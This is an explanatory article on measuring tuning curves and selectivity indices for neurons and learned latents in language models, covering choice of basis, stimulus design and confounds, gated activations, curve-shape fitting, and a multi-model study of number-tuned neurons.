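# Tuning curves and selectivity indices for units in language models

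## What a tuning curve of a language-model unit shows

A tuning curve plots the average response of one component of a nervous system or artificial network as a stimulus changes. Neuroscientists draw these curves for single nerve cells, for example by plotting the firing rate of a cell in the visual cortex against the angle of a line on a screen. Researchers also draw them for components of large language models, with text as the stimulus. They often reduce each curve to a selectivity index, a single number that measures how narrowly the component responds. This work is part of mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to explain a model's behaviour from the computations inside it.

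Tuning curves are much older than language models. In 1958 David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel were recording from cells in a cat's visual cortex and listening to them over a loudspeaker. The cells did not respond to the circular spots of light and dark that they showed the cat. According to *The life of the cortical column*, a history of this research, they had been working on one cell for several hours when they slid a black dot into their instrument and the cell, in Hubel's words, "went off like a machine gun". They later showed that cells in this region respond to a line or edge at a particular angle. For such a cell, the curve of average firing rate against angle is a hump centred on the preferred angle. Butts and Goldman (2006), in *Tuning Curves, Neuronal Variability, and Sensory Coding*, call the tuning curve the standard tool for describing a sensory neuron, with uses from vertebrate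 vision to the wind-detecting cells of crickets.

Researchers began studying artificial networks the same way once the networks worked well enough to be worth examining. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, start the modern history with Zeiler and Fergus, who found in 2014 that the early layers of an image network detected edges. Soon afterwards, researchers looked through recurrent text networks by hand and found single neurons that tracked quotation marks, brackets or the length of a line. In 2017, Radford and colleagues reported a "sentiment neuron" in a text-prediction network, which Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, single out as an influence on many later studies. Researchers also borrowed selectivity indices. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*,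 adapted one from systems neuroscience and applied it to image classifiers.

### From text to activations

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a vector, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers. Each layer of the network then adds something to that vector. If h is the vector as it enters a layer, and one leaves out some rescaling, the layer computes

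h′ = h + Attention(h)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

and passes h″ to the next layer. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. Attention moves information between token positions, so that the vector at one word can come to reflect the words before it. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron, or feed-forward block) works on each position separately. It maps the vector into a hidden layer, applies a nonlinear function there, and maps the result back.

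An MLP neuron is one coordinate of that hidden layer, read after the nonlinearity. Each neuron has a fixed vector of output weights. The MLP multiplies each vector by its neuron's current value and adds the sum to the residual stream. A neuron with a value of 8 therefore adds eight times its vector, and one with a value of 0 adds nothing.

A unit is any scalar inside a network that an experimenter can record for each input. MLP neurons are units, and so are the latents of a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that learns to express a model's activations as sums of a few directions from a large set. A unit's activation is its value at one token of one input.

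The coordinates of the residual stream are also units, but they are poor ones to study. Rotating the stream's axes and adjusting the neighbouring weights to match would leave the model's behaviour almost unchanged, so there is little reason for any single axis to be meaningful. In the hidden layer of the MLP, the nonlinear function acts on each coordinate separately, so a rotation would change the computation. Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023) say in *Neurons in Large Language Models* that they study MLP neurons because the nonlinearity makes meaningful features more likely to line up with the axes.

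Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond strongly to several apparently unrelated concepts. The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so their directions have to overlap. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that polysemantic neurons can also arise without overlap. If two features lie at right angles to each other but at 45 degrees to the neuron axes, each neuron responds to both.

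### The curve and the spread around it

An experimenter in a vision laboratory can rotate a bar of light by ten degrees without changing anything else, but it is seldom possible to change only one property of a text. Numbers come close, and Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) used them in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, a study of 17 models with between 0.6 and 72 billion parameters. They gave each model the sentence "The number is n", with n from 1 to 40, and recorded the MLP neurons at the token for the digits. The text before the number stays fixed, so any change in activation comes from either the quantity or the characters that express it. To separate the two, they also drew curves for numbers written as words, such as "seventeen" for "17".

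Languages are harder. A French sentence and its Tamil translation share no words, and they may differ in length. The experimenter has to collect many sentences in each language and decide how to turn the activations along a sentence into one figure, for example by averaging over its tokens. That figure is the response, r. With s for the stimulus parameter or category, the tuning curve is

f(s) = E[r | s]

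which is the mean response over all stimuli that share the same s. In practice one estimates it by adding up the responses to the recorded stimuli with that s and dividing by their number.

A tuning curve over an ordered parameter such as n can rise, fall or peak in the middle, and the width of a peak is meaningful. For unordered categories, such as five languages, the "curve" is a bar chart. The order of the languages is arbitrary, so slope and width have no meaning and only the heights of the bars are informative.

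The response r can also be binary, 1 when the unit is active and 0 when it is not, in which case f(s) is the frequency of activation. Voita and colleagues used this kind of response with OPT, a family of models from Meta whose nonlinearity turns every negative value into zero, so a neuron is active when its value is above zero. They computed how often each neuron was active at each position in a text, from the first token to the 2,048th. Some neurons were active only within certain ranges of positions, whether the text was Wikipedia, mathematics or code. In one layer of the smallest model, ten such neurons together covered every position.

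A mean does not show how much the individual responses vary. Suppose one unit gives a response of 8 to each of a hundred English sentences, and another gives 80 to ten of them and 0 to the rest. Both have a mean of 8 and so the same point on the tuning curve, but the second is probably responding to something that only a tenth of English sentences contain.

Butts and Goldman attribute the spread in a nerve cell's responses to intrinsic noise, the time over which the response accumulates, and aspects of the stimulus that the chosen parameter leaves out. A language model produces the same activations each time it processes the same text, apart from small rounding differences, so its spread comes almost entirely from what s leaves out, such as topic, wording, sentence length and token position. With one fixed sentence frame, as in the number experiment, each n gives a single activation and there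 is no spread to measure. The curve is exact for that frame, but we can only guess whether it holds for others.

The spread of responses can change which stimulus a cell's responses convey the most information about, even if the mean curve stays the same. Butts and Goldman computed this for a model cell with a bell-shaped curve. When the noise was low, the responses conveyed the most information about angles 37 degrees to either side of the peak, where the curve is steep and neighbouring stimuli give clearly different responses. When they multiplied the noise by four without changing the mean curve, the responses conveyed the most information about the stimulus at the peak.

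### Four meanings of "selective"

Leavitt and Morcos describe class selectivity as how much a neuron's responses differ across classes of stimuli. Slightly more fully, selectivity is how unevenly a unit's responses are spread over a stated set of stimulus categories. The set has to be stated because selectivity depends on it. For example, a unit that responds only to Chinese in a test of English, French and Chinese may respond just as strongly to Japanese.

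Even with the set fixed, "selective" can mean any of four properties. One is that a single category activates the unit more strongly than the others do. Researchers call the category with the highest mean activation the preferred category, and the index that Morcos and colleagues used compares that mean with the average for the other categories.

They may also mean that the unit responds to few categories and stays near zero on the others. This is a different property, because a unit can respond equally to two categories and to nothing else. Such units seem to be common for some languages. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) reports that in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, 93.3% of the neurons its method associated with Chinese were shared with other languages, and 57.6% were shared with Japanese alone. Three methods that look for neurons of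 a single language had missed the Chinese neurons.

A unit may also be selective in the sense that an observer can tell from its activation which category the text came from. For example, if a unit's mean responses to three languages are low, medium and high, and its responses vary little around each mean, an observer can identify the language from its activation. The unit does not have to respond much more strongly to one category than to the others, or be inactive on most text. Morcos and colleagues concede that their index misses this kind of selectivity, because it gives a low score to a unit with a little information about every class.

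The remaining sense is that the model uses the unit's response to tell the categories apart. A tuning curve can't establish this, because it only records what the unit does. Establishing it requires an intervention such as ablation, which fixes the unit's activation at zero or at its mean to see what the model loses. Wu and colleagues note that a neuron can be highly active for a language without being causally important to the model's handling of it. Shi and colleagues rank six claims that one can make about a feature. Being able to read the feature's value from the activations is at the second level, and a demonstrated effect on behaviour is at the fifth. *Agaram 2.5B* (2026), which describes a language model built mainly for Tamil, classes 44% of that model's active neurons as selective for Tamil script, against 14% in each of three Gemma 4 models from Google, but cautions that the figure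 measures neither knowledge nor exclusive use. The same problem arises in neuroscience, where *How Behavioral Constraints May Determine Optimal Sensory Representations* objects to theories that explain tuning curves by the information they carry, because such theories ignore how the animal will use that information, "if at all".

### Four invented units

A made-up example shows how a unit can have one of these properties without another. Suppose an experimenter has recorded the responses of four units to equal numbers of texts from five categories, A to E, which could be five languages. The mean responses are as follows.

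| Unit | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| U1 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| U2 | 8 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| U3 | 8 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| U4 | 18 | 11 | 11 | 11 | 11 |

It is not obvious which unit is the most selective. U1 responds clearly more to one category than to the others, but its mean activation never quite falls to zero. U2's falls to zero on three of the five categories, but it is the same for A and B. In this it resembles the neurons for Chinese and Japanese in Llama. U3 looks like the least selective of the first three, since it responds to four categories. But it is the only unit in the table with a different mean for every category, so it is the only one whose activation could identify all five.

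U4 is U1 with 10 added to every mean. A measure that depends only on the differences between means is the same for both units, while one that depends on their ratios makes U4 look much flatter. The extra 10 adds the same vector to the residual stream whatever the text is, which a constant term in the model's weights could also do. It therefore carries no information about the category, and perhaps an index should ignore it. But few people would describe a unit that is strongly active on everything as selective. Offsets of this kind also matter in the brain, where, according to *Unsupervised approach to decomposing neural tuning variability*, additive shifts are among the ways a cell's tuning varies.

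Some common measures rank U1 first and others rank U2 first. U3 can also rank first, depending on the spread of the responses, which the table omits. If U3's responses stay within a tenth of their means, a single activation is enough to identify the category, but if they typically deviate by 5, it gives little information about the category.

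## Choosing units and stimuli, and recording the responses

The four invented units came with their mean responses. To measure these in a real model, an experimenter has to choose units, texts, and a rule for turning a unit's activations across each text into one response. Each choice can change which units look selective.

### The unit and its basis

The activations at one point in a network form a vector, and a unit is usually one coordinate of it. A basis is the set of axes that defines the coordinates, so a different basis gives different units. Suppose that U1 and U2 are two coordinates of the same layer and that someone rotates their axes by 45 degrees. The new units are

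V1 = (U1 + U2) / √2

V2 = (U2 − U1) / √2

and the same formulas give their mean responses, since the average of a sum is the sum of the averages.

| Unit | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V1 | 11.3 | 6.4 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| V2 | 0.0 | 4.9 | −0.7 | −0.7 | −0.7 |

V2 responds mainly to B, although neither U1 nor U2 responds more to B than to A. The rotation loses no information, because rotating back recovers the original units. So before relying on V2's selectivity, we need a reason to think its axis matters to the network's computation.

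Coordinates of the residual stream offer little such reason, because rotating the stream would give every coordinate a new tuning curve but, as *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) proves, need not change the model's outputs. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) also reports that the residual streams of separately trained models with the same architecture differ by what looks like a random rotation, so the tuning curve of the 500th coordinate in one model can't be used to predict that of the 500th in another.

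In practice some coordinates do stand out, but this may be a by-product of the optimizer. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) ruled out layer normalization and the finite precision of computer arithmetic as causes, and tentatively attributed the effect to Adam, a common training algorithm that rescales the updates separately for each dimension. A later LessWrong post, *Adam Optimizer Causes Privileged Basis in Transformer*, supports this explanation with experiments on small models, in which the favoured axes disappeared when stochastic gradient descent replaced Adam.

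One advantage of residual coordinates is that every transformer has them in the same place. In *The LLM Language Network*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2024) recorded the output of every block in 18 models and studied the most language-selective units as a group. A model with 32 blocks and 4,096 coordinates per block has 131,072 units.

Researchers usually plot single-unit curves for MLP neurons, whose axes the nonlinearity favours. These neurons should be read before the matrix that maps back to the residual stream, because the MLP's output no longer has the favoured axes. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured the difference in Llama 3.1 8B by searching for the smallest set of units that preserved the model's choice between singular and plural verbs when all other units were fixed at their means. The sets were about 100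 times smaller with hidden-layer neurons than with coordinates of the MLP's output. In most open models, the hidden-layer neurons can be read at the input to a matrix named "down_proj", which is where Wu and colleagues recorded their number neurons.

The latents of a sparse autoencoder have a learned basis. For an activation vector x, the autoencoder computes

f = g(W x + b)

where each row of W is the direction that one latent reads and g sets most of the results to zero. Training rewards the autoencoder for using few latents at a time. High selectivity is therefore partly built in, and a comparison in which latents turn out more selective than neurons is partly a comparison of training objectives.

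Latents can still represent concepts that no neuron does. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, tested 1,500 two-word phrases on transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but learn to reproduce what an MLP computes. For each phrase, they chose the best-matching transcoder latent and the best-matching neuron, then checked whether each one's strongest activation in a corpus of web text fell on that phrase. It did for 75.6% of the latents and almost none of the neurons.

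But latents are less firmly tied to the model. In one comparison by Shabalin and Piotrowski, about 9,800 of some 32,000 latents had a close match in a second transcoder trained from a different random initialization, and 7,600 of those 9,800 were near-copies of individual MLP neurons. The tuning curve of a latent without a match may reflect one training run of the transcoder rather than the model. Arora and colleagues add that learned units leave part of the activation unexplained and are subject to splitting and absorption. In splitting, one concept is divided among several latents. In absorption, a general latent fails to activate on inputs where a more specific one does, so a latent for French might not activate on French recipes.

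Neurons are thus a sensible default, and latents are a second choice where the concept is too specific for any neuron. Layer depth also matters. In Gemma 3 4B, latents that nearly copy a neuron account for almost none of the transcoder's activity in early layers but over half from the middle of the network on. Shabalin and Piotrowski suggest that neurons in early layers may be more polysemantic.

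### Templates and natural text

A template such as "The number is n" controls wording, length and position, but a tuning curve measured with it may hold only for that sentence, and the experimenter has to know in advance which parameter to vary. Labelled natural text, such as Wikipedia articles in five languages, shows how the unit behaves on the kind of text the model normally processes, but texts with different labels also differ in other ways.

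A unit that seems selective for a broader property may be responding only to particular tokens. In the 66-billion-parameter OPT model, Voita and colleagues found 5,351 neurons that respond to between one and five tokens and almost nothing else, whatever the context. One of them detects "weather", capitalized or not, so it would look like a neuron for English in a comparison of English and French forecasts. A simple check is to find the tokens that contribute most to a unit's response, remove them from the data and redraw the curve.

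Word frequency is harder to remove, because common and rare words differ in many ways. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) kept the task fixed, copying a token from earlier in the text, and drew the tokens from four frequency bands. They ran an automatic search for the connections that do the copying. The search returned different connections for each band, and more of them for rare tokens. Yet the connections found for one band also worked on the others, and in all but the smallest model, the connections shared by most bands achieved at least 99% of the performance. The study compared connections between whole components, so the result doesn't carry over directly to single units, but it shows that frequency alone can produce an appearance of specialization. When the stimuli are numbers, frequency varies with the parameter being tested, because small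 and round numbers are more common than others, so a curve that jumps at 10, 20 and 30 may be following frequency.

Longer texts reach later token positions, where some neurons are active because of position alone. A Tamil text will do this if the tokenizer cuts it into more tokens than an English text with the same content. The experimenter can cut all texts to the same number of tokens or compare activations only at the same positions. AlKhamissi and colleagues used 240 sentences of twelve words and 240 strings of twelve non-words, and matched their equations, computer code and random characters to these in number of tokens.

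Script is a confound whenever the languages being compared have different alphabets. Serbian is a useful test because people write it in both Cyrillic and Latin letters. A unit that responds to Serbian only in Cyrillic is probably responding to the alphabet, so Russian text should activate it too.

Where two properties always occur together in natural text, one can separate them by constructing all four combinations. A normal sentence has both familiar words and grammar, so AlKhamissi and colleagues also used scrambled sentences (words without grammar), sentences with invented words in place of the content words (grammar without the words), and scrambled versions of those (neither). Write S, W, J and N for a unit's mean responses in that order. The effects of words and of grammar are then

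words = (S + W − J − N) / 2

grammar = (S + J − W − N) / 2

Suppose a unit has S = W = 8 and J = N = 1. The effect of words is 7 and the effect of grammar is 0. For a second unit with S = J = 8 and W = N = 1, the effect of words is 0 and the effect of grammar is 7. Comparing only sentences (S) to scrambled non-words (N) would give a difference of 7 for both units, so it wouldn't distinguish them.

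### Which token to read

In the models discussed here, a token's activations depend only on that token and the ones before it. Text after a number therefore can't affect a reading taken at the number, so testing whether a curve holds in other contexts requires changing the text before it. If the tokenizer splits 17 into "1" and "7", the experimenter should take the reading at the "7", because activations at the "1" don't depend on the "7". For the same reason, the last token of a spelled-out number is the safest place to take the reading.

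A property like language has no single token at which to read a unit's value, and the mean and maximum over the text can differ greatly. If a unit has a value of 20 at one token of a ten-token sentence and 0 at the others, its mean is 2 and its maximum is 20. A unit with a steady value of 2 has the same mean but a maximum of 2. The mean suits properties present throughout a text, and the maximum suits properties that appear at one word.

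The maximum also grows with length. Suppose a unit fires at random on 1% of tokens. The probability that it fires at least once in T tokens is

1 − 0.99^T

which is 10% for ten tokens and 26% for thirty. If the translations into one language are three times as long, the unit will appear to prefer that language. This matters for matched translations, which have the same meaning but rarely the same length. Wu and colleagues used the maximum when they ranked neurons by how strongly they responded to Chinese and English.

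### The first token

The beginning-of-text token needs separate treatment. Voita and colleagues left it out of their search for token detectors because it accounted for most of the activations of many neurons. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) reports a residual-stream coordinate with a magnitude of 17,536 at the first token in Pythia-410M, a small open model. That one value would contribute 877 to a mean over twenty tokens.

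The first token's large activations come mostly from its position. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) attributes them to the first token being able to attend only to itself. Attention there reduces to the same linear map for every prompt, which pushes the vector towards a direction that an MLP then amplifies. In nearly all the models tested, this happened whatever the first token was. Deleting the special token is therefore not enough, because an ordinary word would then take its place. It is better to start every text with the same token and leave that position out of the analysis.

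Other tokens can have similar effects. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) lists full stops, commas, line breaks and light words such as "the" and "is" among the positions that attract unusual amounts of attention, so recording responses at the full stop that ends a sentence is risky. In *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (2025), tokens in a long run of "the" attracted about as much attention as the first token of a normal sentence. Responses to a template that repeats one word many times may therefore reflect this effect instead of the intended one.

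### Negative activations

OPT's nonlinearity, ReLU, zeroes every negative input, so we can call a neuron "off" when its activation is exactly zero and count how often it is on. In certain layers of the largest OPT model, over 70% of neurons stayed at zero throughout more than 20 million tokens, so they have no tuning curve to draw.

Newer models mostly use smoother functions. One is SiLU, defined as

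SiLU(z) = z / (1 + e^(−z))

which is close to z for large positive inputs and dips slightly below zero for moderate negative ones, with a minimum of about −0.28. GELU has a similar shape. Many models also have a gate, and *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (2026) names PaLM, Llama and Qwen among the families with the gated version of SiLU. Each neuron then has two sets of input weights. They give two numbers, g and u, and the activation is

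a = SiLU(g) × u

If g is 4 and u is 3, the activation is 11.8. If u is −3 instead, the activation is −11.8, and the neuron subtracts as much of its output vector from the residual stream as it added when u was 3. When g is −1, the activation is small and has the opposite sign to u.

The two inputs may also depend on different properties of the text. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), which examines how Llama adds an offset to a starting value, describes a neuron whose gate depends on the starting value while u depends on the offset. The neuron's curve over the starting value would turn upside down if the experimenter chose an offset that made u negative.

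The overall sign of a gated neuron is arbitrary, because reversing the signs of both the weights that produce u and the output weights leaves the neuron's effect unchanged (Gerstner and Schütze, 2025, *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*). For U1, this reversal would turn the means of 8, 1, 1, 1, 1 into −8, −1, −1, −1, −1. A rule that takes the category with the highest mean as preferred would then pick one of the other four categories instead of A, even though the model's behavior is the same.

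One neuron can also have positive activations for one concept and negative activations for another. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (2026) describes a neuron that reached 2.76 on code with comparison and negation operators, and −4.53 on a sentence with the words "it wasn't until 1817". If a category contained both kinds of text, the responses could cancel out, making the neuron appear unresponsive to the category.

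Shabalin and Piotrowski avoid this by treating each gated neuron as two units, one for each sign:

r⁺ = max(a, 0)

r⁻ = max(−a, 0)

Each half has its own non-negative tuning curve, which avoids problems with indices that divide by a sum of means. The researchers count a half as "on" at a token if its activation is among roughly the 50 largest in the layer, and as off otherwise. This cutoff is a convention, so anyone who reports firing frequencies for a gated model should check that the result holds with a different one.

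Treating SiLU as if it were ReLU can discard small negative values that models use to process grammar. Kong, Ning and colleagues (2025) tested this in Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen3 8B in *Negative Pre-activations Differentiate Syntax*. They chose the 1% of neurons in each layer whose inputs to the nonlinearity departed most from a bell-shaped distribution, and set only the negative inputs to zero. The models became much worse at telling grammatical from ungrammatical sentences. As a control, they zeroed the negative inputs of the neurons with distributions closest to bell-shaped, adding neurons until the models predicted text equally badly. This took between 20% and 50% of the neurons and left the models' grammar largely intact. On eight tests of general ability, however, the control harmed Llama more, raising errors by about 11 percentage points, compared with 4 in the main experiment.

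This is good evidence that negative inputs carry information in some neurons. It doesn't show that negative inputs do so in most neurons, because Kong and colleagues picked the neurons for their unusual distributions, and the same change to a random 1% of neurons had much less effect. They also changed g, and a negative g can produce an activation of either sign. An experimenter who saves only the activation can't tell whether a small positive value came from a small positive g or from a negative g and a negative u.

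### The same thing in two formats

Comparing a unit's tuning curves for numbers written as digits and as words can help to show whether it responds to quantity or to particular characters. The usual measure of agreement is the correlation over n between f₁(n) and f₂(n), the unit's mean responses to the number n as digits and as a word. A high correlation makes it unlikely that the unit is detecting particular digits, since number words such as "seventeen" contain none.

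A low correlation is more ambiguous. The unit may respond to digits as characters, or it may respond to quantity in a form that the model has not yet computed at the last token of the word, in which case the result could differ at a later layer. If either curve is nearly flat, small irregularities determine the correlation, so the experimenter should look at both curves before drawing a conclusion.

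High correlations can also mislead. Correlation ignores scale, so a unit that responds ten times as strongly to digits as to words can still score 1. The two formats also share more than quantity, since "two" and "2" are both common, and "thirty-seven" and "37" are both rarer and longer. For this reason, Wu and colleagues compared their number neurons with randomly chosen neurons, whose digit and word curves already correlated well above zero.

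Translations can help show whether a unit responds to meaning or to particular words. If a unit's responses to forty topics in English correlate with its responses to the same topics in Chinese, it probably responds to something about the topic. If they don't, it may be responding to English words. When language is itself the parameter, matched translations hold the topic constant, so a preference for Chinese can't come from differences in topic. Wu and colleagues used 44 sentence pairs for this, such as a remark about the weather and its translation.

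### A protocol for one parameter

An experimenter who wants tuning curves for numbers in Gemma-2-2B could reasonably test the range from 1 to 40, and should include every number in it. *Arithmetic in the Wild* describes neurons in Llama whose activation repeats every five or every ten numbers. A test that used only 10, 20, 30 and 40 would measure a neuron that repeats every ten numbers at the same point in each cycle, so its curve would look flat.

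The experimenter then writes twelve sentence frames that end in the number, such as "The number is", "The answer to the question is" or "She counted to". "My daughter is" would be a poor choice because it brings in associations with age. The experimenter puts each of the 40 numbers into every frame, once as digits and once as a word, which makes 40 × 12 × 2 = 960 prompts. Every prompt begins with the same beginning-of-text token, and the experimenter records the response at the last token of the number. It helps to keep a few frames aside to test any neuron chosen using the others.

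For each neuron and format, the curve plots the mean response over frames at each n. The error bars should come from the variation between frames, since running the same prompt again adds no information. If the twelve responses at n = 17 have a standard deviation of 2, the standard error is 2/√12, or 0.58, and a 95% interval extends about 1.3 to either side of the mean. This interval describes how much the mean might change with other frames of the same kind.

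Some frames may raise or lower the whole curve. If one frame gives 5, 6 and 7 for three numbers and another gives 9, 10 and 11, the error bars on the mean are wide even though both curves have the same shape. Subtracting each frame's average over all n before computing the error bars removes this difference. The experimenter should report both versions, because the one without subtraction describes the level of the response and the one with subtraction describes its shape.

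It is best to save the signed activations of every neuron before any averaging, along with the number, frame, format, token and position for each reading. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) reports 239,616 MLP neurons in Gemma-2-2B, so 960 readings at two bytes per value take up about 460 megabytes. Saving g and u as well triples the size, which still fits on a laptop. The same file should include the exact model version and numerical precision so that others can reproduce the curves.

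## Reading the shape of the curve

Suppose the categories A to E of the invented units were the numbers 1 to 5, so that the order of the bars mattered. U3's means of 8, 6, 4, 2 and 0 would form a falling straight line. U2's curve would be a step, high at 1 and 2 and zero from 3 on. U1's curve would be high only at 1, and because the range stops there, we couldn't tell whether this was a narrow peak or the end of a longer fall. Such shapes are easier to tell apart over a range of 1 to 40.

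### Preferred value, width and slope

The preferred value is the number at which the curve is highest. On a broad curve, a small error in one response can move the highest point a long way, so a weighted average is often more stable:

n* = Σ n (f(n) − b) / Σ (f(n) − b)

where b is the baseline, the lowest value of the curve. This works for a single peak well inside the range. Near an edge, part of the peak is missing and the average lands too close to the middle.

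The half-width at half-height measures how quickly the response falls off on either side of the peak. Suppose a unit has a baseline response of 1 and a response of 9 at its preferred value, 18. Half-height is midway between 1 and 9, at 5. If the curve passes through 5 at 14.4 on the left and 22.5 on the right, the half-widths are 3.6 and 4.5. One can report both or their average.

This curve is lopsided, but 18/14.4 and 22.5/18 are both 1.25, so these two points would be equally far from the peak on a logarithmic axis. If other units have the same ratio, one that prefers 4 falls to half-height at 3.2 and 5, and one that prefers 32 does so at 25.6 and 40. Width is then proportional to preferred value. This is Weber-like scaling, after Weber's law, which holds that the smallest difference a person can detect between two stimuli is proportional to their size. With enough units, an experimenter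 can test for it by fitting

log h = c + k log n*

where h is the half-width. A k of 1 is Weber-like scaling, and a k of 0 means that width doesn't depend on the preferred value.

The slope at n, roughly (f(n+1) − f(n−1)) / 2, is how much the response changes from one number to the next. It is close to zero at the top of a smooth peak.

### Fitting four common shapes

| Shape | Formula | What the parameters mean |
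|---|---|---|
| Monotonic | f(n) = a + c·n | c is the slope |
| Bell | f(n) = b + A·exp(−(n − μ)² / 2σ²) | μ is the preferred value; the half-width is 1.18σ |
| Step | f(n) = b + A / (1 + exp(−(n − k)/w)) | k is the threshold; a small w makes the step sharp |
| Periodic | f(n) = a + c·cos(2πn/T) + d·sin(2πn/T) | T is the period; √(c² + d²) is the size of the swing |

Fitting each formula means choosing the parameters that minimize its squared distance to the measured curve. The usual score is R², the share of the curve's variance that the fit explains. A formula with more parameters can fit the same points better just because it is more flexible, so formulas are best compared on data not used in the fit.

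Replacing n with log n in the first two rows gives a rise that slows as n grows and a bell with Weber-like width. Many monotonic curves are neither straight nor logarithmic. For these, the rank correlation is a safer measure than the slope of a line because it depends only on whether the response keeps rising with n.

For periodic curves, one can try each plausible period T and keep the best. But the formula assumes a smooth wave, and the curve of a neuron that fires only at 10, 20, 30 and 40 is more like a row of spikes. One can instead average the responses over all n with the same remainder after division by T and measure how much variance these averages explain. This test is biased toward long periods. With 40 numbers, averages for a period of 10 explain about 23% (9/39) of the variance of pure noise, and averages for a period of 20 explain about 49%.

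### Number neurons in 17 models

In August 2026, Wu and colleagues studied the shapes of number neurons' tuning curves. They ranked MLP neurons by their linear correlation with n on some of the numbers from 1 to 40, then measured the best neuron's correlation on the rest. That correlation was between 0.68 and 0.98 in all 17 models, far above the chance level they found.

The top neurons in this ranking were all monotonic, but this is little evidence that language models represent quantity by how strongly a neuron fires, because ranking by linear correlation with n strongly favours monotonic neurons. A bell-shaped tuning curve centred on the middle of the range rises as much as it falls, so its correlation with n is zero however strongly the neuron is tuned. An off-centre bell centred at 8 with a σ of 3 has a correlation of −0.64, which would still rank it far below a neuron with a straight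 tuning curve. Anyone who saw only that correlation would think the neuron's response simply fell as n increased.

Wu and colleagues therefore ranked the neurons again by how well a parabola fitted each curve. They divided the numbers into odd and even, fitted the parabola on one half and scored it on the other, and kept the 30 best neurons in each model. They classed a neuron's curve as a bell if, over all 40 numbers, the parabola's R² exceeded the line's by more than 0.15 and its turning point lay between 5 and 36. In the main text they also require a negative quadratic term, which excludes U-shaped curves.

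| Family | Models | Bells among the top 30 | Digit–word correlation of bells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 4 | 17–43% | 0.64–0.69 |
| Phi | 2 | 13–27% | 0.59–0.68 |
| Mistral | 2 | 17–40% | 0.60–0.70 |
| Gemma | 2 | 0–23% | 0.51–0.69 |
| Qwen | 7 | 0–10% | 0.01–0.64 |

Five of the seven Qwen models and the larger of the two Gemma models had no bells in the top 30. But among all well-tuned neurons, Wu and colleagues found hundreds to thousands of bells in every model.

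The last column averages the digit–word correlation over all these well-tuned bells. In the Llama, Phi and Mistral models, between 73% and 83% of bells had a correlation above 0.5. The clearest example is a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B that peaks near 18 and has almost the same curve in both formats, with a correlation of 0.96.

Randomly chosen neurons in these three families averaged between 0.30 and 0.51. The margin was large in Phi and modest in Ministral-8B. Random neurons are also a lenient comparison, because many of them probably have nearly flat curves. A stricter comparison would use neurons whose curves are just as smooth but not bell-shaped. Even so, many of the neurons with bell-shaped curves in these families probably respond to something close to quantity. The evidence is much weaker for Qwen, where the average in one model was 0.01.

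### What the parabola test accepts and misses

The criterion for a bell can be checked on idealized curves over the numbers 1 to 40, where the true shape is known.

| Curve | R² of line | R² of parabola | Gain | Turning point | Counts as a bell? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bell at 20.5, σ = 10 | 0.00 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 20.5 | yes |
| Bell at 20.5, σ = 3 | 0.00 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 20.5 | yes |
| Bell at 20.5, σ = 1 | 0.00 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 20.5 | no |
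| Step, off up to 8 and on from 9 | 0.48 | 0.77 | 0.29 | 27 | yes |
| Fast rise that levels off, 1 − e^(−n/5) | 0.56 | 0.88 | 0.32 | 27 | yes |
| log n | 0.83 | 0.95 | 0.12 | 34 | no |

The step and the levelling curve both count as bells, although neither falls after it rises. A parabola can fit a rise followed by a plateau only by curving downward, so it peaks somewhere on the plateau. The same happens for any sharp step that switches on just above a number from 2 to 12. The logarithm does not count as a bell because its gain is slightly too small.

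The test also misses real bell curves that are narrow. A neuron that responds only to numbers very close to 20 fails the threshold. One with a σ of 3 passes but has an R² of only 0.39, so it would rank below the step and the levelling curve and might never reach the top 30. Periodic neurons are even harder to find this way, because a parabola fitted to a wave with a period of 10 has an R² of at most about 0.04.

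The percentages in the family table could therefore be too high or too low. Part of the difference between Llama and Qwen could be that monotonic neurons level off sooner in one family than in the other. It is safer to conclude that some neurons do peak, because the curve of the Llama neuron that peaks near 18 visibly falls on both sides. Ranking by linear correlation would hide such neurons regardless of the threshold used to classify a curve as bell-shaped.

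A simple check is whether the response falls again past the fitted peak. If the peak is at 27, for example, the experimenter can compare the mean response at 25 to 29 with the mean at 36 to 40, using error bars from several sentence frames. If the two means are about equal, the curve is a plateau. Fitting both the bell and step formulas and comparing them on held-out numbers takes more work but uses the whole curve.

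### Counting the characters in a line

Some units respond to quantities that never appear in the text. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026, first published online in October 2025), Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in text wrapped to a fixed width. The model receives tokens, which differ in length, so it has to compute how many characters are already on the current line. The researchers rewrapped a collection of prose at maximum line widths from 15 to 150 characters, then averaged the activation of each crosscoder latent at each character count. A crosscoder is a relative of the sparse autoencoder that covers several layers at once.

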